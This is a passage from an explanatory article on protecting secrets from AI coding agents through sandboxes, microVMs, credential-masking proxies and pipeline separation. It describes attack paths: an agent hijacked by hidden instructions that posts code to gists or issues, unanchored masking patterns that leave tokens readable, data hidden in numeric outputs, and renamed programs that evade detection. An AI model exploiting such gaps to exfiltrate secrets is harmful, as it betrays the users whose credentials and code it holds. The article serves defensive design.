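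The sandbox was tested with ten credential files, including one in an invented folder, `~/custom_vault`, to represent a secret that no list would include. On Linux, commands could read none of the ten. The Mac version also blocked all ten, but it works from a list of denied patterns, and the list printed in *Aegis OS* includes `custom_vault`. The Mac result therefore doesn't show whether the sandbox protects secrets that nobody has listed. *Aegis OS* explains that Mac developer tools read from too many system locations for an allowlist to be practical. That justifies leaving the system directories open, but not the home directory, which Claude Code can close to reads on a Mac.

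For comparison, *Aegis OS* tested an imitation of coding agents' built-in sandboxes, set to block `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.gnupg`. Commands could still read four of the ten files, including `.npmrc` and `.git-credentials`. The paper's list of locations puts seven of the ten outside the blocked folders, so four may be an undercount. The imitation was also stricter than some real products, such as Claude Code, whose default rules should leave all ten readable.

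An early Linux version passed the credential test only because a mount in the wrong order had hidden everything, including the agent's own workspace. The attacks failed because almost nothing worked. Tests of a closed-read setup should therefore also check that the agent can still read and build the project.

The rest of the disk stays readable on Linux, including the copy of Ana's key in `/srv/backup`, unless she lists that location. The agent works on a copy of the project without the `.git` folder. This keeps passwords in old commits away from the agent but also hides the project's history. The copy would normally still include `.env`.

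### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives programs their own file system but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products. The container-based product reported exactly the host's kernel version, while the three microVM products each ran a separate kernel. Code inside a container can therefore exploit some flaws in the host's kernel, even when the container holds no secrets.

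Both keep files secret by mounting only the folders the user chooses. Programs inside can't open anything else. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for Macs that mounts only the folder in which the user starts it. If the agent needs another file, it runs `sk-drop` with the file's path, and the user approves or refuses in a dialog outside the virtual machine.

Claude Code itself runs inside SideKernel, so its Read tool, hooks and local tool servers can't see the home directory either.

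A virtual machine doesn't protect anything in the folders it mounts. In SideKernel, the agent can read, change or delete every file in the current folder, so starting it in the home directory exposes every file there. According to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*, an organization can prevent developers from mounting their home directories in Docker's sandboxes by listing the folders they may mount, but its rules don't control which files an agent reads inside a mounted folder. Without such a policy, developers can mount any path.

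The main difficulty is having to rebuild a working environment. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 used a sandbox and 7 had stopped using one. Of these 33, eight complained that they had to set up their shell, tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with ports and networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional and university circles, and a third worked in security, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, a problem that easier setup won't solve.

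SideKernel is designed to reduce this work. It copies the user's Claude skills and plugins into the machine, and a `save` command keeps installed packages for later sessions. But the guest system is Linux, so an agent in it can't test a native Mac application. A `save` after a bad session could also preserve whatever the agent changed, so it's safer to save before the agent starts work.

### Startup times

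Coding agents run many short commands, and a delay before each one adds up. Wang and Zheng list these approximate startup times:

| Sandbox | Time to start |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between programs and the real one | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, tested only part of this list. They timed the command `echo` on a laptop-class processor and took the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 ms. Ordinary Docker, which uses a background service with administrator rights, took roughly 264 ms, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They didn't time Docker without administrator rights, so the 300 ms figure is less well supported, though it is plausible given the 264 ms they measured.

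*Aegis OS* reports that starting a trivial program under Seatbelt on a Mac takes 6.7 ms on average. This figure also comes from the system's developer. Prasakis gives no startup time for SideKernel.

If an agent runs 200 commands and each gets a new sandbox, the total delay is

200 × 0.006 s = 1.2 s with Sandlock, and 200 × 0.3 s = 60 s with Docker.

Few people start a new container for every command, so the annoying minute of waiting is rare. If Ana starts one container in the morning and the agent runs all its commands there, she waits 0.3 seconds once. Startup time matters mostly when each command needs different limits. For a whole session, the hours spent on setup matter more.

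### How a masked token reaches its destination

The agent needs some secrets to do its work, so the sandbox can't simply hide them. Ana might want the agent to open pull requests on GitHub, which requires her access token. If the sandbox blocks access to the token, the request fails. With credential masking, commands get a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token.

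In Claude Code, a masked GitHub token takes this route:

1. Ana marks the environment variable `GH_TOKEN` as masked in her user settings, and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive the real value. She also adds that host to her allowed domains and turns on decryption in the proxy.
2. When a sandboxed command starts, Claude Code sets `GH_TOKEN` to a placeholder that changes with each session. A command that prints the variable prints only this.
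3. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, puts the placeholder in its request as if it were a token, and encrypts the request.
4. The proxy checks that the host is allowed, decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which receives a normal login.

If a malicious script sends the variable to another allowed host, that host gets a useless string. But if Ana leaves out the list of recipients in the first step, the proxy supplies the real token to every domain she allows.

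The proxy has to decrypt the traffic because the placeholder is inside the encrypted part of the request. If Ana forgets to turn decryption on, the placeholder reaches GitHub, which rejects it, so the request fails but the token doesn't leak. Decryption also causes the certificate problems described earlier. On a Mac, `gh` and other tools written in Go may refuse the connection when they run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's usual fix is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have access to the user's stored credentials and masking has no effect. People who run their own decrypting proxy can instead use a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, whose name suggests that it weakens network isolation.

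Claude Code ignores masking entries in a project's own settings files. A masking entry lets the proxy send a real credential to a specified server, so a downloaded repository could otherwise use one to send the credential to its author's server.

### Where masking fails or doesn't fit

Many tools keep their tokens in files instead of variables, and here Linux and macOS differ:

| What Ana masks | On Linux | On a Mac |
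|---|---|---|
| An environment variable | Commands see a placeholder | Commands see a placeholder |
| A file | Commands see a copy with a placeholder in it | Commands can't read the file |
| A file in which the pattern finds no secret | By default, commands can read the real file | Commands can't read the file, as long as the file limits are on |

On a Mac, masking a file has the same effect as denying read access to it, and any tool that logs in with that file stops working in the sandbox.

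The last row is dangerous because it can leave a secret readable. A configuration file usually holds more than the secret, so Ana can give a pattern that marks which part to replace. If her pattern matches only tokens that begin with `gho_` and GitHub later issues her one with a different prefix, the pattern will match nothing. By default, Claude Code then only warns and skips the entry, so the agent can read the new token. Anthropic chose this default for files where a secret may legitimately be absent, and recommends the stricter value, `deny`, if the pattern might miss a secret that is there.

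Claude Code handles other problems with masking more safely. It blocks commands from reading the file or directory at all if the entry names a directory or uses a wildcard, or if the file is larger than 8 MiB or isn't plain text. A user who has seen these cases may expect a failed pattern to block reads too.

Some services never receive the secret. A program that calls Amazon's cloud, for example, uses its secret key to sign each request. If the program has only a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and replacing the placeholder with the real key afterwards doesn't correct it. Claude Code's proxy identifies these requests by the placeholder for the access key's public half and signs them again with the real key, so Ana has to mask both halves together. Re-signing doesn't work for streaming uploads or for links that a program signs in advance.

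Masking also doesn't suit the database password in Ana's `.env`. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so nothing would replace the placeholder with the real password before it reached the server. Claude Code can mask just the password in a database address. A program that reads the address can then start normally, but it still can't log in. Ana would do better to give the agent a test database with invented data and a password that works nowhere else.

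### A hidden credential can still be used

Masking keeps an agent from copying a token, but the agent can still use the token on every approved host. If Ana's token can delete repositories, a command can send a deletion request containing the placeholder, and the proxy will make the request valid.

Masking the token stops an attacker from stealing it and using it from any computer until Ana revokes it. The attacker instead has to act through her machine, during the session and within her network rules. The attacker can still do a lot of damage in that time, so the token's permissions matter as much as the mask.

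In Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host machine adds credentials in a similar way. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists the domains that receive each credential. For GitHub, these include `gist.github.com`, where users publish short pieces of text. An agent following hidden instructions might publish Ana's source code there without seeing her token.

*Aegis OS* limits the use of a token with rules about each request. In its example, the token works for reading and posting under one organization's repositories and for looking up the user's own account. The proxy does not add the token to requests that create a gist or delete an issue, even though they go to the same host as the permitted requests. An agent allowed to post issues can still put source code in one, as *Aegis OS* acknowledges. Its scanner recognizes standard key formats but not ordinary code or disguised text.

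The part of a request that the proxy changes also matters. For most services, Docker's proxy overwrites only the header that carries the login. Docker also has an experimental option for unusual services that makes the proxy replace the placeholder wherever it appears. If Ana used that option for a service where people post messages, a command could post the placeholder as a message. The proxy would replace it with the real token, and everyone who can see the message could copy the token. *Aegis OS* blocks requests that have a placeholder in the body or the query part of the address, which prevents this.

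Git needs separate handling because one connection can carry changes to any branch. When a user runs Claude Code on the web, the agent works in a cloud sandbox that never holds the user's GitHub token. According to Anthropic, git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, for instance that git is pushing only to the branch set for the session. It then attaches the user's token and forwards the request to GitHub.

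The proxy checks the repository and the branch, so its control is more specific than a domain allowlist. A hijacked agent can still push bad code, or a file containing a secret, to the branch it is allowed to use. Ana has to catch either one when she reviews the branch.

A program called an SSH agent holds a user's SSH key and signs login requests for other programs, so they never need to read the key. Docker's sandboxes forward requests to the SSH agent on the host, so processes in the sandbox can ask for signatures but can't copy the key. While the sandbox runs, they can still log in as Ana to any server that accepts her key and that the network rules allow.

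Credentials can also end up inside the sandbox despite the proxy. In Docker's product, a plug-in package can request the real login token, and logging in to some third-party agents from inside the sandbox leaves the token there. If a SideKernel user first logs in to Claude from inside the virtual machine, the credentials stay there briefly until SideKernel moves them to the Mac's password store and deletes them from the virtual machine.

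### Separating private data from the network

Masking works for a token because a proxy can supply it at the last moment, but it doesn't work for a customer file that the agent has to analyze. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such a task into stages with different limits, connected by pipes, which pass one program's output to the next.

Their example has two stages. The first runs `cat` and is allowed to read a folder of private data. The second runs `tr`, which turns the text into capitals, and has no access to that folder. An attacker who takes control of `tr` still can't open any other file in the folder. Wang and Zheng confirmed in a test that a stage without access couldn't read a private folder that the adjacent stage could.

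In this example, though, `tr` receives the whole file through the pipe, so it could send all of it out if it had network access. The separation helps only if the first stage passes on less than it reads.

Suppose Ana wants to upload monthly sales totals from her customer file. One stage reads the file without network access and outputs twelve numbers. The next has network access and sees only those numbers. An attacker who controls the second stage learns the totals and nothing else. An attacker who controls the first can hide data in the totals. If each has six digits, together they can carry

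12 × log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 239 bits,

which is enough for 29 characters of ordinary text. That could be one customer's name and phone number, but not the whole file. A program between the stages could check that the output has the right format, and Ana might notice totals that make no sense.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can access but not what it writes to the pipe, and that it can't tell whether the pipeline's author divided the task sensibly. Many coding tasks are hard to divide. An agent fixing a bug may switch many times between reading an error report, looking up documentation and changing the code.

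As with any command, the model provider receives whatever the last stage prints. For the sales report, that is twelve totals, which Ana may find acceptable. If she let a hosted model read the customer file and write the summary itself, the provider would receive the whole file.

A simpler form of separation is to remove access once it is no longer needed. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't. A program that uses Sandlock can cut off the network when it sees the test runner start. Wang and Zheng warn that a malicious program can avoid being recognized by using another name, so this is an extra precaution rather than a boundary. It also doesn't protect private files that the tests need. Sandlock's live changes tighten the rules, so those files must already be readable while the packages are installing and the network is open.

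### Matching the approach to the secret

How to protect **credentials** depends on whether the agent needs them. Most agents never need Ana's SSH key or her cloud login, and closing her home directory to reads hides both without a list of secret files. If the agent does need a credential for a web service, a masked token with narrow permissions is better than a readable one. After reviewing code changes, Ana can push them herself in a few seconds, so the agent doesn't need a credential for that.

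**Private documents** are the strongest reason to use a separate file system. An agent working on a program doesn't need Ana's tax returns, and if she mounts only the project, no tool in the container or virtual machine can read them. If the agent needs one document, she can add it, but the model provider will probably receive its contents. For calculations on a sensitive file, a fixed program without network access can read the file and pass on only the result.

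**Source code** that the agent edits has to stay readable, so closed reads can protect Ana's other projects but not the one the agent is working on. Placeholders won't work either, because the compiler has to read the actual code. Ana has to rely on network rules to keep this code from outsiders, and only a model on her own hardware keeps it from the provider. If the build uses files that the agent never has to edit, such as Roy's licensed models, a build broker can keep most of their content from the agent.
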